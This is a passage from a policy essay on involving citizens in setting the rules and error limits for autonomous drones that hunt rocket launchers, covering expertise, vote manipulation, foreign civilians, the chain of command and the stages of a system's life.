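**Expertise.** Most people do not know how target recognition works, and even the chatbot experiment excluded those who had never heard of generative AI. They can still judge which mistakes are worse. A panel could hear from engineers, pilots and people who have investigated civilian deaths, then say how many missed launchers it would accept to avoid one wrongful strike. Engineers would then turn that answer into a system setting, much as DARPA's researchers turned medics' priorities into numbers, but using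 citizens' priorities instead.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting numerical limits with methods based on the median, the middle answer. If five people would accept 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 false alerts in every hundred, the average is 11.6 but the median is 2, so one extreme answer has little effect. The paper also suggests that organisations with technical knowledge could represent the public. That would improve the advice but make it stakeholder input rather than the public's own. Lack of expertise seems the easiest of the five obstacles to overcome, because juries and legislators regularly make decisions that require expert help.

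**Manipulation.** A foreign government would have good reason to interfere in a vote on another country's weapons, and an open Polis vote would be quite easy to disrupt. Suppose about 80 per cent of each of two groups supports a rule, which gives it a score of 0.64. Thirty fake accounts then join and all vote against it. If the software treats them as a third group, it multiplies the score by 1/32, which lowers it to 0.02.

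Beltoft and colleagues simulated attacks on a better-protected process, in which 1,000 citizens propose rules and a committee of 50 votes on them. Half the committee members are developers, and the other half are chosen by lottery from the citizens. The researchers counted the process as robust if at least 90 per cent of the adopted rules were harmless in at least 95 per cent of runs.

| Attack | Share of hostile citizens the process could withstand |
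|---|---|
| Proposing harmful rules | 55% |
| A mixture of both attacks | 65% |
| Flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because the simulation assumes that every developer is honest. Hostile citizens therefore hold only about 14 of the 50 seats even when they make up 55 per cent of all citizens. When trusted members held no more than a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, nearly every rule the committee adopted was harmful. When trusted members held three-quarters of the seats, the committee was safe whatever the citizens did. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves citizens with less power. In defence, officials would presumably hold the trusted seats, and a committee they controlled would be secure mainly because the public could not decide anything.

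Most of this danger comes from letting anyone join. If the organisers choose members by lottery from a list of addresses, check their identities and have them meet in person, an enemy has to find and influence those members after they are selected. It could still spread propaganda to the whole country, but elections face the same threat.

The people most likely to die in a mistaken strike usually live outside the country that carries it out and have no vote there. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder and think those it affects more may deserve more weight. The technology to consult people abroad exists. OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries, and the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya, according to Blair and colleagues.

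War makes this much harder. An enemy government could punish people for taking part or tell them what to say. Bachmann and colleagues also propose a test that no one should end up worse off for having stated a preference. A consultation in a war zone could fail this test badly. A villager who asks an army not to bomb the market reveals where people gather. If the army respects the request and the enemy learns of it, the enemy may put its launchers there.

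Governments would also resist giving foreigners real influence. If 50 civilians from a likely war zone joined the vote on rule B as a third group, and ten of them supported it, the score would fall from 0.41 to 0.09. Few ministries would let a rule be blocked this way by people in a country they might have to attack.

A ministry can protect foreign civilians by other means. The law of war covers them whether or not they can vote. In peacetime, the Red Cross and groups that investigate civilian deaths could bring evidence to the people who write the rules, and refugees could describe what earlier strikes did. This would inform officials about foreign civilians' interests, but it would not mean that those civilians had consented. No method of combining votes solves this problem, because it depends on whose votes a state is willing to count.

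**The chain of command.** Suppose a citizens' panel decides that drones must never strike within 200 metres of a school, and a supplier trains a model to follow the rule. The enemy parks a launcher 150 metres from an empty school. The commander has a lawful target, but the rule stops the drone from attacking it. After the dispute over supplier limits, the Department would probably see this as a supplier interfering in an operation. The rule's public origin would hardly help the supplier, because the D.C. Circuit's majority held that a company's actions matter rather than its reasons for them.

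The public's rule should therefore reach the model through the Department. The panel would advise, and Congress or the Secretary would decide whether to adopt the rule. Officials would then write it into the system's requirements, with any exceptions, and commanders would learn it before a mission as they learn the rules of engagement. A drone that held its fire under this rule would be operating as the chain of command intended. However, officials could ignore the panel, so they should at least have to publish its advice and their reasons for rejecting it.

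Labelling some rules as contested could also help, but only where there is time for a person to decide. Software that recommends targets to an analyst can flag that a case falls under a contested rule and leave the choice to the analyst. A drone that has lost contact cannot refer the choice to anyone, so its commander would have to choose between versions of the rule before launch.

### Where the public could take part in a system's life

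Bachmann and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into stages and look for collective decisions at each one. Their framework was not designed for a particular industry and does not cover monitoring. The following division roughly applies their approach to the drones that hunt for rocket launchers, with monitoring added.

| Stage | Who could usefully have a say | What they could decide or advise on |
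|---|---|---|
| Authorising a kind of use | The public, then Congress | Whether drones may hunt without contact at all |
| Setting requirements | The public on priorities; experts on numbers | Which errors are worse, and how many are acceptable |
| Collecting and labelling data | Experts, including military lawyers | Which images to use, and what counts as a launcher |
| Choosing a design | Experts | Whether reviewers can find out why a drone attacked |
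| Training | Experts, following rules already adopted | How to make the drone follow those rules |
| Testing and approval | Officials and testers, with oversight by Congress | Whether the drone meets its limits |
| An attack under way | The commander and operators only | Whether to launch, continue or call off the attack |
| Review afterwards | Investigators, Congress and the public | What went wrong, and whether to change the rules |

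The public has its best opportunity to contribute at the start. People can consider a question about a whole kind of weapon with little secret information, they have time to learn about it, and their answer does not interfere with any commander's orders. Saying no also costs less then, because nobody has yet spent money on the drones. An assembly could propose a rule, and the defence committees could put it into the yearly authorisation act.

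In the middle stages, the public's role is mostly indirect. Few citizens could choose between two designs, but they could ask for a feature, such as a record that lets investigators reconstruct each attack. Data is largely a matter for experts, but people who know a region may recognise things that engineers miss, such as that local farmers' lorries look like launchers from the air when they carry irrigation pipes. The Department could learn this from refugees or aid workers without revealing anything about the drone.

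The public can't take part in the tests, but an assembly and Congress could agree beforehand on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Otherwise the testers or a programme manager must set that limit, probably under pressure to deliver.

Once the drones are in the air, there is no time for outside input. A commander who had to wait for advice from voters, legislators or a panel of experts could lose the soldiers she is trying to protect. Anything the public wants from the drones must therefore be built into their limits or the commander's training before launch.

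The Department could try the 2023 method with much less risk on GenAI.mil, where many of the people affected by a mistake would be its own staff. Staff could vote on how an assistant should behave when it drafts a performance review or summarises a complaint, and the resulting rules could go into the instructions that every model on the portal receives. Officials would quickly find out whether the models followed the rules, because the people who voted would be using the models every day.
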